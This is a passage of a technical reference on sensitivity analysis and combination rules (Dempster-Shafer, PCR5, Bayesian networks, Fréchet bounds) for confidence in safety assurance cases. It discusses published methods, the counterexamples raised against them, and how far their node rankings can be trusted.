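The analyst can pinch an assumption about dependence in the same way. If nobody knows how the two claims are related, confidence that both hold could be as low as 0.40, by the sum-of-doubts rule, or as high as 0.80. Establishing that they are independent narrows this interval by 30%, compared with 19% for settling claim 1 and 50% for settling claim 2 while the dependence remains unknown. An analyst who assumed independence from the start would not see that the dependence is the second most useful thing to investigate.

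An analyst can also calculate slopes, but with uncertain inputs each slope becomes an interval. Under the product rule, the slope for claim 1 is the confidence in claim 2, between 0.60 and 0.80. The slope for claim 2 lies between 0.80 and 0.95, so claim 2 still ranks first. Ferson and Tucker point out that when such intervals overlap, no strict ranking exists unless the analyst picks a single figure for each, such as the midpoint.

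### Pinching under Dempster's rule

Pinching cannot rank two sources that address the same claim. Under Dempster's rule, the width of the output is

plausibility − belief = u1 × u2 / (1 − K),

where u1 and u2 are the two sources' masses on "unknown". If either mass is zero, the width is zero, whatever the other source contributes. Pinching source 1 and pinching source 2 therefore both give a reduction of 100%. Halving the unknown mass instead, with the other half split equally between "true" and "false", gives 48% for source 1 and 47% for source 2, which hardly separates them. Even a source with 0.5 on "true" and 0.5 on "false" removes all the width, although it favours neither answer.

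A more useful calculation moves all of a source's unknown mass to "false", then to "true", and compares the resulting confidence in the claim. For source 1, confidence becomes 0.889 and 0.974 respectively. For source 2, it becomes 0.877 and 0.950. Source 1 has the wider range, so it matters more to a team that wants to know how far the answer could move. A team worried about losing confidence would care more about source 2, which has the lower worst case.

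All four figures lie outside the original interval of 0.901 to 0.938. Ferson and Tucker regard a Dempster-Shafer calculation as a kind of sensitivity analysis because its output encloses the results that the uncertain inputs allow. This holds for the product rule, where every choice of points within the input intervals gives a result between 0.48 and 0.76, but not for Dempster's rule, because assigning the unknown mass also changes the conflict that the rule discards. An assessor should therefore not read a belief of 0.901 as the lowest confidence that further investigation could produce.

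### Strong conflict and Zadeh's example

As conflict (K) grows, the divisor 1 − K shrinks and magnifies small changes in the masses. When source 1 is combined with source 2, moving 0.05 of source 2's mass from "unknown" to "false" lowers belief by half a percentage point. When source 1 is instead combined with the earlier hostile source (0.10 true, 0.80 false, 0.10 unknown), the same shift in the hostile source lowers belief from 0.493 to 0.429, more than six percentage points.

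Zadeh's example is an extreme case of this. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 of the combined mass as conflict and gives the tumour a belief of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Suppose the second doctor moves 0.01 from concussion to meningitis. The products are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for meningitis and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the tumour, so belief in meningitis rises from 0 to 0.99 and belief in the tumour falls from 1 to 0.01. Moving only 0.0001 would make the two diagnoses about equally likely.

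An analyst could easily miss this instability. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the belief in the tumour is 1 whatever positive masses the two doctors give it, as long as one doctor puts the rest of the mass on meningitis and the other puts it on concussion. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the two tumour masses would therefore give a slope of zero, and the result would look robust.

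A claim in an assurance case is either true or false, so Dempster's rule cannot favor a third possibility, but its result can still be unstable. If one source assigns 0.99 to "true" and 0.01 to "unknown", and another assigns 0.99 to "false" and 0.01 to "unknown", belief in the claim is 0.497. If the second source moves 0.009 from "unknown" to "false", belief falls to 0.090. When sources contradict each other this strongly, the result depends almost entirely on which of them assigned less mass to "unknown". Few experts could say whether that mass should be 0.01 or 0.001.

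### Discounting the sources and changing the rule

One reply is that analysts should always check the level of conflict before accepting a result from Dempster's rule. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this trivially true, but objects that analysts have no theory for determining beforehand how much conflict is too much.

Another reply is that the inputs are at fault. According to *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, Zadeh published his criticism in 1984 and Haenni answered it in 2005. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* gives a version that follows Haenni, in which meningitis and concussion each keep a plausibility of 0.99 and the tumour has only about 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That is fair as a point about the mathematics, but the original requires each doctor to rule out the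 other's diagnosis completely, and an analyst who finds such a zero in an assurance case should question it.

Analysts usually remove such zeros by discounting. They give each source a reliability r, multiply its masses on specific answers by r, and move the remainder to "unknown". *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) treats this as a step before Dempster's rule whenever the sources are not equally reliable. Both doctors in the table have the same discount.

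| Reliability of each doctor | Belief in tumour | Belief in meningitis | Belief in meningitis after the second doctor moves 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.660 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.495 |

A 1% discount removes the absurd diagnosis, but the result is still very sensitive. With a 10% discount, the same shift moves belief by less than three points. The reliability is therefore an important input, and the analyst should vary it along with the masses. *Infinite classes of counter-examples* also objects to analysts who discount only after seeing a result they dislike. Analysts would meet that objection by setting each source's reliability from its record before combining the sources.

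Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them on a milder version of Zadeh's example, in which each doctor gives 0.9 to a favoured diagnosis and 0.1 to the tumour. The conflict is then 0.99, and all of the following rules give the tumour a belief of 0.01:

- Smets's rule leaves the 0.99 as unassigned conflict, which allows for the possibility that the true answer is not on the list.
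- Yager's rule moves the 0.99 to "unknown".
- Dubois and Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to "one or the other", so "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.81.

For a claim that is either true or false, "one or the other" means "unknown", so the last two rules give the same result. PCR5 instead splits each conflicting product between the two answers in proportion to the masses that produced it. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* prefers PCR5 because Dempster's rule can give one source "dictatorial power" over the result. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* notes that this kind of redistribution behaves much like averaging.

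The next table again shows the two sources that contradict each other about a true/false claim, before and after 0.009 of the second source's mass moves from "unknown" to "false".

| Method | Belief before | Belief after | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.497 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Dempster's rule, both sources discounted by 10% | 0.471 | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| Yager's rule | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
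| PCR5 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.493 |

Dempster's rule is the only unstable method here, but the others have drawbacks. PCR5 gives a nearly even balance with almost no ignorance, although one of the sources must be badly wrong. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, which seems the most reasonable answer, but its result can depend on the order of the sources. For example, two sources might assign 0.9 to "true" and a third 0.9 to "false", each leaving 0.1 unknown. If the analyst combines the two favourable sources first and then adds the unfavourable one, belief in "true" is 0.10. If one of the favourable sources comes last, it is 0.83. Combining all three in a single step removes the dependence on order and gives 0.10.

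The choice of rule affects the sensitivities even when the sources mostly agree. In the original example, moving 0.10 of source 2 from "unknown" to "false" lowers belief by 0.01 under Dempster's rule and by 0.08, from 0.73 to 0.65, under Yager's rule. An analyst can run the analysis under both rules and attribute any change in ranking to the rule. No rule can identify which of two contradictory test reports is wrong, so when K is high, the engineers should investigate the contradiction before ranking the evidence.

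### Testing the rules instead of the argument

In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, Wang, Guiochet and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to "preliminarily validate" their approach by checking whether its propagation formulas behave sensibly. This purpose differs from that of Guiochet and colleagues' earlier tornado diagram, which was meant to find the weak points of a particular safety case.

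One could test the formulas by checking whether more support for a premise ever lowers confidence in the conclusion. Under Dempster's rule, moving a source's mass from "unknown" to "true" never lowers belief in a true/false claim, as long as the sources don't totally conflict. One could also check whether belief in the conclusion drops close to zero when a premise it needs is refuted. The weighted average fails this second test, as the example with ten safety requirements showed.

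The number of premises also matters. Nešić and colleagues describe Wang's method as accepting at most two premises per argument, although the 2019 paper gives rules for any number. They also warn that Dempster-Shafer rules may give unrealistic results when many beliefs are combined. For example, under Dempster's rule, ten independent sources that each give 0.2 to "true" and leave 0.8 unknown produce a belief of 0.89. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the sources really are independent. Two such sources produce a belief of only 0.36, so a test with just two would not lead an analyst to question the result.

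High sensitivity can be a good sign in such a test, because a formula whose output didn't change with the evidence would be useless. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* evaluates Certus, a language that represents confidence with fuzzy sets, and treats sensitivity as one of the properties related to its trustworthiness. In a finished safety case, by contrast, high sensitivity to one test report is a reason to check that report.

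The two kinds of analysis also need different inputs. Developers of a formula can try invented masses across the whole range from 0 to 1, but a team looking for the critical node has to use the masses from its own argument, choose a realistic change for each node, and follow the effect up to the top claim.

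## When several pieces of evidence depend on one condition

Most of the rankings described so far come from changing one node at a time, but pieces of evidence often fail together. If a test instrument was out of calibration, every result obtained with it becomes doubtful, wherever that result appears in the argument.

How much a one-at-a-time analysis misses depends on how the argument uses the evidence. Suppose a claim needs ten test reports, each with 99% confidence. The product rule then gives 90% confidence in the claim. Lowering one report to 90% reduces confidence in the claim to 82%, so an analyst who tries each report in turn sees the same moderate drop ten times. Lowering all ten reports to 90% together reduces confidence in the claim to 35%.

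The gap is wider when the items are alternatives. In the unreachable-code example, testing and static analysis together give 99.5% confidence if they are independent. Confidence is still 90% without the tests and 95% without the static analysis, so losing either one appears to matter little. A condition that invalidated both would leave no support. One-at-a-time analysis is therefore most misleading about redundant evidence, which developers add to protect the conclusion.

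An argument tree has no way to draw a condition that several pieces of evidence share. Each item of evidence sits at the end of its own branch and links only to the claim it supports. If two test reports in different branches came from the same instrument, the tree does not record it, and the branches may not join until several levels up. A side-claim can state that two methods are independent, but it applies only to its own step in the argument.

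Confidence calculations that follow the tree have the same gap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, and acknowledges that its rules for combining evidence assume independence. It lists representing shared information sources as an important next step. In a Bayesian network, an analyst can add a node for the shared condition, with an arrow to everything it affects, but finding out which nodes to add is harder. The specification node in the testing network is one example, with arrows to the system and the oracle.

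### Searching a safety case for shared causes

Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, propose searching for conditions that several pieces of evidence depend on. They started from a real safety case in which somebody discovered, after release, that a piece of verification equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. They want to find such weaknesses before release, through warnings such as "if this engineer cannot operate this device, confidence in the top claim collapses". The team can then check the engineer's competence or have a colleague repeat some of the work.

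Their method attaches details, which they call aspects, to each evidence node:

- the person who produced the evidence and the person who approved it
- the serial numbers of the equipment used
- the times of submission and approval
- the length of the document, and whether it is formal, semiformal or informal
- whether the approver reviewed the content or only confirmed that the authors had followed the correct process.

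The example is an invented but realistic train controller. It reads the train's speed, position and permission to proceed, shows the driver the results of its calculations, and applies power or brakes. An independent monitor makes a coarser calculation and stops the train if the controller issues an unsafe command. The argument has to cover availability as well as safety, because a train that never moved would meet every safety constraint, but another train might run into one that had stopped on the line. The argument has 58 claim nodes, 5 strategy nodes and 42 evidence nodes. Three claims support the top one: that the developers have a strong safety culture, that they built the system rigorously, and that somebody monitors it in operation.

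Hobbs and colleagues calculated confidence with noisy-OR and noisy-AND, and wrote a separate program to examine the aspects. The program looked for documents nobody had approved, approvals that came too soon after submission, and people who had approved many documents in a short time. When it found a suspicious approval, it lowered confidence in everything else the same person had approved and recalculated confidence in the top claim.

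One warning concerned a 29-page verification report that an approver called Jane Green accepted 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission. She also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%, the largest effect the paper reports.

This figure measures how much confidence would fall if her reviews were poor, not how likely they were to be poor. Her speed is weak evidence against her, since 2 hours and 52 minutes for 29 pages is about six minutes a page. The figure also depends on how far the program lowered each approval. Hobbs and colleagues do not report that amount or the starting confidence. They say they work with ratios, so the reduction is presumably relative, and a starting value of 90% would fall to 29%. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn against the spurious precision of figures like 73.3662625%,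 and "about two thirds" would have been enough here.

The result does establish that one person's work can support most of a safety case without the tree showing it. The paper does not report the effect of lowering confidence in each of Green's approvals separately, though this would be easy to add, so it is unclear how much of the fall a conventional analysis would have missed.

Entering the aspects by hand was tedious, especially the dates and times. Hobbs and colleagues expect real projects to avoid this by linking each node to the company's configuration control system, which already stores most of the details. They also suggest that a large language model could do the scanning. The list of possible aspects has no natural end, however. They point out that an analyst who includes the equipment might equally include its supplier and the supplier of its components. The search finds only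 the kinds of sharing that somebody thought to record. People can also evade it, for example by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it. The method has not yet been tried on a real safety case, or on one with more than 105 nodes.

### How much a second leg adds

A database can show that pieces of evidence share an approver or an instrument. A shared assumption is harder to find, because two lines of argument can depend on it even when their documents, people and tools are all different. Engineers have long used multiple lines of argument, called legs, in case one fails. For example, the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs for the software of its primary protection system.

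Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain what a second leg is meant to achieve. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real use. Suppose the assessor is only 99% sure of that assumption and gives no credit if it is false. The limit on doubt is then

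0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199.

Doubling the number of tests would reduce the first term to about 0.01%, but total doubt would still be 1.01%, and no amount of further testing could bring it below 1%. Adding a second leg that does not need the assumption can reduce total doubt below that limit.

Multiplying the doubts about two legs assumes that the legs are independent, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think is unlikely in practice. For instance, a single failure in testing would also refute a proof that the software has no faults. But they allow that a second leg built to avoid the known weaknesses of the first might do even better than an independent one.

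Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, put this into a Bayesian network. One leg tests the system, and the other verifies it mathematically against its specification. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The network has six nodes:

| Node | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Specification correct | nothing |
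| True probability of failure on demand | specification |
| Test oracle correct | specification |
| Test result | system, oracle |
| Verification result | system, specification |
| Claim accepted | test result, verification result |

They studied only the best case, in which the tests reveal no failures and the verification succeeds. They simplified the mathematics with two pessimistic assumptions, that a bad oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against an incorrect specification. They kept the twelve parameters as symbols for as long as possible, because a numerical calculation would have given the result for only one set of values.

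Both legs depend on the specification, so an error in it can invalidate both the verification and the oracle. One calculation gives the specification a 0.8 probability of being correct and compares two cases that differ only in the assessor's belief about how specification errors and oracle errors are related. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, doubt about the claim after both legs succeed is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as high.

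Littlewood and Wright's best-known result is that a second leg can cut doubt to about a third, from 0.12 for either leg alone to 0.045 for the two together. They give the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle as 0.075, which would mean that errors tend to occur together. But the probabilities they print have a covariance of −0.075, and a recalculation for this reference reproduces all three published doubts from those probabilities. In their example, the oracle is therefore correct 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when it is right. They say that the opposite relationship is more likely.

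The table shows the same calculation with other covariances. In every row, the specification is correct with probability 0.65, the oracle is correct with probability 0.50, and verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.120. Only the first row corresponds to published results.

| Covariance | Oracle correct if specification wrong | Doubt, testing alone | Doubt, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.075 (as printed) | 71% | 0.124 | 0.045 |
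| 0 | 50% | 0.126 | 0.069 |
| +0.075 | 29% | 0.129 | 0.091 |

When errors tend to occur together, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Littlewood and Wright's other examples are consistent with this. In one with a covariance of +0.06, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both legs together leave 0.062, so adding verification removes about a sixth of the doubt left by testing.

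Even the middle row is far above 0.015, the result of multiplying the two legs' doubts. The main reason is that each leg's figure already includes the assessor's prior confidence in the claim, about 80% here, so multiplying counts it twice. Correcting for this gives about 0.07. The 95% and 90% in the unreachable-code example would need the same correction if they included a prior. With an 80% prior, the two independent results would together justify 97.7% confidence rather than 99.5%.

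To combine two single-leg networks into a two-legged network, an analyst must work out how the assumptions of the two legs are related, because neither original network includes that relationship. Littlewood and Wright found it straightforward to split their model into separate legs, but there is no standard operation for combining separate legs into one model.

### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

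A passed test can lower confidence in a system, although sensitivity analysis usually assumes that it raises confidence and measures only by how much. Littlewood and Wright found such cases using a numerical search. In one, the assessor begins with 99.583% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After the system handles 17,921 test demands without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.803%.

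This happens because the assessor believes that, if the specification is correct, the system fails about once in 2,500 demands. That rate comfortably satisfies the claim, but it should still produce around seven failures in a test of that length. A test with no failures is therefore suspicious, and a broken oracle would explain it. The assessor's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because a bad oracle often goes with a bad specification, doubt about the specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%, which lowers confidence in the system.

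A second example concerns two legs that each help on their own:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.9627% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Adding the verification to the tests multiplies doubt by 88. Littlewood and Wright explain that the tests cast doubt on the oracle and so on the specification, which weakens the verification. Judging by their figures, this effect seems to account for only a small part of the increase. The tests raise doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the successful verification then raises it to 3.7%. The assessor thought that even a correct specification would lead to a fault-free system only about 1% of the time, and that a faulty system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. Since every system was assumed to pass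 against an incorrect specification, passing was evidence that the specification was incorrect.

Both examples depend on extreme parameters and the pessimistic assumptions. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all of these beliefs, and they do not claim that such reversals happen in practice. In their search, they found no case where adding helpful tests to a helpful verification lowered confidence. They also prove that, in their model, failure-free tests cannot lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system never fails.

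The reversals reflect ordinary reasoning, though. An engineer who sees a perfect result from a difficult test will check whether the test was working. In a network that copies the argument, a good result cannot lower confidence in the oracle, so the network will always show the result as helpful.

### What a failed side-claim leaves standing

When nobody can model the dependence between two legs, the analyst can at least calculate its limits. Fréchet's bounds hold however the legs are related. For legs with confidences c1 and c2, they are

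max(c1, c2) ≤ confidence that at least one leg is right ≤ min(1, c1 + c2)

max(0, c1 + c2 − 1) ≤ confidence that both are right ≤ min(c1, c2).

The lower bound in the second line is the sum-of-doubts rule. The first line applies to alternatives such as testing and static analysis. With 95% confidence in testing and 90% in static analysis, the combination gives at least 95%, and exactly 95% if the legs are fully dependent, so that static analysis is wrong whenever testing is. If the legs are independent, the combination gives 99.5%, and doubt is a tenth as high. Weaker legs leave a wider range: for two legs at 49%, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 74% if they are independent, with limits of 49% and 98%.

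With 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are sufficient and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's total was 89.5%. That is below the 95% limit because their rule gives no credit if the side-claim is false. But a second method cannot make the first one worse merely by failing to be independent of it. If independence is all that fails, the stronger leg still stands, as in Guiochet and colleagues' account of alternative arguments, where one support preserves some confidence when the other has none. The following calculation, made for this reference, uses the Fréchet lower bound for that case:

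0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

Confidence is now 99.05%, and the ranking changes as well.

| Node | Slope, no credit if the side-claim fails | Top claim if node false | Slope, stronger leg stands | Top claim if node false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-claim | 0.995 | 0% | 0.045 | 95% |
| Testing | 0.090 | 81% | 0.190 | 90% |
| Static analysis | 0.045 | 85.5% | 0.045 | 95% |

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, the side-claim is the most critical node by a factor of eleven. Under the second calculation, testing is the most critical, and the side-claim only ties with static analysis. Both calculations use the same confidence figures for the three nodes, but the order changes because they make different assumptions about what a failed side-claim means. Many analysts would make this assumption without noticing when they choose a formula.

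Each rule suits a different kind of failure. Suppose both methods examined the source code, and the compiled code differs from it. Neither result is then strong evidence about the software in the machine, so giving no credit is reasonable. The Fréchet bound does not contradict this, because it assumes that the 95% already allows for every way in which testing could be wrong. If the assessor's 95% instead assumes that source and compiled code match, testing alone gives only 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, once doubt about that condition is included. Adding the second method then raises confidence to 89.5%.

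The side-claim in the example combines the two conditions, and an analyst can separate them. Suppose confidence is 95% that the methods are sufficient, meaning that they address the software that will actually run, and 95% that they are independent. If insufficiency removes all credit and dependence leaves the stronger leg standing, then

confidence = 0.95 × (0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 94.3%.

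The slopes, which are again this reference's own figures, are 0.99 for sufficiency, 0.14 for testing, 0.045 for static analysis and 0.043 for independence. Based on these, the team should first compare the source code with the compiled code. Further work to show that the two methods fail independently would come last.

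## Whether the rankings can be trusted

In the unreachable-code example, changing the convention completely reordered the nodes while every confidence figure stayed the same. The side-claim came first under one convention, and testing came first under another. A team that can work on only one node in its last month needs to know how far to trust the ranking. Most published criticism concerns the calculated confidence in the top claim, but a method can get that figure wrong and still rank the nodes correctly.

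### Counterexamples built from the methods' own cases

The publications behind the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed mostly offer a worked example with a plausible result. Such an example cannot show that a method is trustworthy, but a single implausible result is reason to doubt it. Graydon and Holloway therefore reproduced each example as far as the publication allowed, then changed a few inputs or the number of branches. They kept the original rules and similar weights so that nobody could dismiss the outcome as misuse of the method.

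They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce. For the third, Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, they did not understand the example's nodes well enough to build a fair variant. Five of the counterexamples are below.

| Method | Argument | Change | Result for the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | The developers have dealt with 21 hazards | Someone entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, so belief in that proof falls from 0.80 to 0.05 | Belief falls from 0.801 to 0.765 |
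| Denney and colleagues | The autopilot calculates the angle of attack correctly | The air-speed probe fails more often than its limit allows | The most likely level falls from "high" to "medium" |
| Zhao and colleagues | The system is safe because hazards A and B are gone | Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence falls from 90.0% to 86.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | An airport X-ray scanner cannot give too much radiation | A proof strongly supports the software and a test strongly contradicts it | Belief is 0.90, compared with 0.94 in the original example |
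| Cyra and Górski | The developers have dealt with 20 hazards | Confidence is "very high" for 13 hazards and "high" for three, instead of certain for nearly all | Confidence falls from "very high" to "very low" |

In the first four cases, the output hardly changes in response to information that should stop a deployment. Ayoub and colleagues, for example, reject an argument when the unknown mass is large compared with belief, but the argument with the worthless proof passes that test because its unknown mass is only 0.096. Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault. It rates a system with small doubts about many hazards about as badly as one with good evidence that a hazard is still present.

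Results can also depend on how the analysts divide up the hazards. Yamamoto's method averages ratings from −2 to 2. If an engineer thinks that one hazard out of ten is probably still there, the system scores 1.85, close to "strongly satisfied". Grouping the other nine hazards into a single broad one lowers the score to 1.25, although the system and the evidence are the same.

Graydon and Holloway report a larger case of this for Ayoub and colleagues' method, in which merging 19 of the 21 hazards cuts belief from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be an arithmetic error. Three hazards remain after the merger, and their average belief is 0.555, but dividing their sum by 21 instead of 3 gives the published 0.079. The corrected fall is still large for a change of labels, but it no longer makes an acceptable argument unacceptable.

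Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these uses of probability theory and Dempster-Shafer theory to be trustworthy, though they do not claim that either theory is wrong. They place the burden of proof on the people who propose the methods, and say that no one should rely on such a method to decide which critical systems to deploy until strong direct evidence exists. They expect some readers to object that confidence has to be assessed somehow, even with an unproven technique. They reply that a number of unknown quality may be riskier than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, since readers might trust the number more. They answer the argument that calculation is at least systematic by saying that a systematic method can still give an untrustworthy result.

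### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism of the older methods but argue that it does not apply to their own. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the defeaters. If the proof for a hazard were worthless, the case would fail this review, and the assessment would stop until somebody repaired it. Counter-evidence would count as a defeater, so the team would have to resolve it before calculating confidence.

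This protects the decision, but it relies on the reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas, like most others, respond little to one weak subclaim among many. They also hope that the calculation will expose subclaims that reviewers accepted with less certainty than the rest. An average over 21 hazards would hardly expose one, because reducing the confidence for a single hazard from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. The analyst would notice the 0.70 sooner by reading the list of inputs.

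Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection about dividing up hazards with a small example. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, replace the stronger one, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because evidence split into ten parts would give less confidence in each part. That may be true of a test campaign, but it is false of hazards, because a team that is 95% sure it has dealt with a broad hazard must be at least 95% sure about every part of it. A better answer is to use their own weighted average and give the ten parts together the half share of the weight that the original subclaim had, which keeps the result at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway had noticed that every published example with weights over hazards used equal weights, and that no publication explained how to choose them.

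For Zhao and colleagues' case, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence that hazards A and B are gone, the result is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, 76.5% if it is 85%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%. These values are far more sensible than the originals, though reviewers would already have rejected an argument with only 0.1% confidence in its hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby misquote that 0.1% input as 0.01%.

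### Which counterexamples also damage the ranking

Cyra and Górski's method gives much too low a confidence value for systems with many small doubts, but it still ranks the right hazard first. Their rule multiplies beliefs, so if one hazard has a belief of 0.2 and nineteen others have a belief of 1, the slope is 1 for the first hazard and 0.2 for each of the others, leaving aside their scaling functions.

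In Ayoub and colleagues' case, whether the ranking can be trusted depends on the measure. The first 20 hazards all have the same slope, 1/21, so ranking by slope does not single out the one with the worthless proof. That hazard comes first when hazards are ranked by how much the total would rise if each proof were perfect, with a gain of 0.045 against 0.010 for the others. It comes last when they are ranked by how much the total would fall without each proof, with a loss of 0.002 against 0.038, because its proof contributes hardly any belief.

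Denney and colleagues' network also takes a weighted average, so its sensitivity to each input equals that input's weight. In Graydon and Holloway's reconstruction, the probe has a quarter of the weight and the correctness of the computation has half. A sensitivity analysis would therefore rank the computation as twice as important as the probe, but only because the analyst chose those weights. The autopilot needs both, so the ranking is as unreliable as the overall confidence value.

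Zhao and colleagues' case is worse, since the error lies in the sensitivity itself. The published results fit the formula

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × (1 − c)),

where c is confidence that the hazard list is complete. The slope for completeness is 0.036, and the slope for the claim that hazards A and B are gone is about 0.99. A team that followed this ranking would check the hazard list last. With Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication and c at 85%, the slopes are 0.90 for completeness and 0.85 for the two hazards, so the list comes first.

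In the X-ray example, Duan and colleagues combine the subclaims about the software and a timer interlock with a logical "or". Belief is 0.49 in the software subclaim and 0.81 in the interlock subclaim, which gives slopes of 0.19 for the software and 0.51 for the interlock. The analysis would therefore rank the interlock first, although the failed test concerns the software. But the top claim is that the developers have eliminated *all* causes of excess radiation, which suggests that both subclaims are needed. If the analyst multiplies the beliefs instead, the slopes become 0.81 for the software and 0.49 for the interlock, and the software ranks first.

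Dividing up hazards can also distort a ranking. In the example with subclaims at 95% and 50%, replacing the strong subclaim with ten equally weighted parts lowers the slope of the weak one from 0.50 to 0.09. Any node elsewhere in the case with a slope between those values would then rank above it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

### The combination rule can outweigh every input

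Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to one step whose three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The confidence column below comes from their table, and the slopes were calculated for this report.

| Rule | Relationship between the subclaims | Confidence | Slope, 0.90 | Slope, 0.85 | Slope, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, dependence unknown | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
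| Product | All needed, independent | 0.612 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average | Separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weighted average | Separate parts, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Largest value | Alternatives, fully dependent | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of doubts | Alternatives, independent | 0.997 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

Another rule covers subclaims that build on one another, such as detecting an attack and then responding to it. It gives 0.761, but uses two conditional confidences, 0.89 and 0.95, instead of 0.85 and 0.80.

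If each of the three confidences could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, varying any one of them across that range under the product rule changes the total by less than 0.08. Varying all three together moves the total from 0.51 to 0.73, while changing the rule moves it from 0.55 to 0.997. In a tornado diagram, a bar for the rule would be almost six times as long as the longest bar for an input. Tornado diagrams usually omit this bar because the analyst chooses the rule before starting.

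Treating the whole range as uncertainty would be unfair, because Bloomfield and Rushby intend each rule for a different relationship between subclaims. An analyst who knows the relationship can discard most of the table. However the subclaims depend on one another, confidence lies between 0.55 and 0.80 if all three are needed and between 0.90 and 1 if any one is enough. These ranges do not overlap, so whether all the subclaims are needed matters more here than any of the estimates. The analyst can often settle that question by reading the claim carefully.

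A weighted average of confidence across hazards is easy to misapply. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, hazard 1 alone carries 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone carries 30%, and all other cases carry 10%. Confidence in the three is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. If the parent claim is that the developers have dealt with every case, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, because a claim that needs all three parts cannot be more probable than the least probable part. The average is instead the probability that the system will cope with the next hazardous situation.

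Both questions are reasonable, but they give different rankings. The average ranks hazard 1 first because it has the most weight, while the product ranks the other cases first because confidence in them is lowest. An analyst cannot say which part of the argument is critical without first deciding exactly what the parent claim means.

The results of an analysis that varies the inputs but keeps the rule fixed therefore depend on that rule, and the analyst should say so. It is sensible to repeat the calculation under every rule that the wording of the claim permits, and to call a node critical only if it ranks near the top under all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises of this kind when nobody knows how strongly two subclaims are correlated. In the table, the subclaim at 0.80 ranks first under the product, but the one at 0.90 ranks first under the weighted average and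 both rules for alternatives. If the team cannot narrow the choice of rules, it has no ranking to report and should next find out how the subclaims are related.

### When a ranking survives errors in the inputs

Analysts often defend invented inputs by saying that only the relative results matter. Hobbs and colleagues say they work with ratios, and Bloomfield and Rushby value the relationships among their figures more than the figures themselves. This defence holds in only some arguments.

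The testing network suggests that the rankings can be trusted even when an entry is wrong. Its disputed entry is how often a bad oracle passes an incorrect system. Whether that entry is 0.30 or 0.857 determines whether a system that has passed meets a 99.5% threshold, but the specification, the oracle and testability rank in the same order with either value on each of the four measures from reliability engineering.

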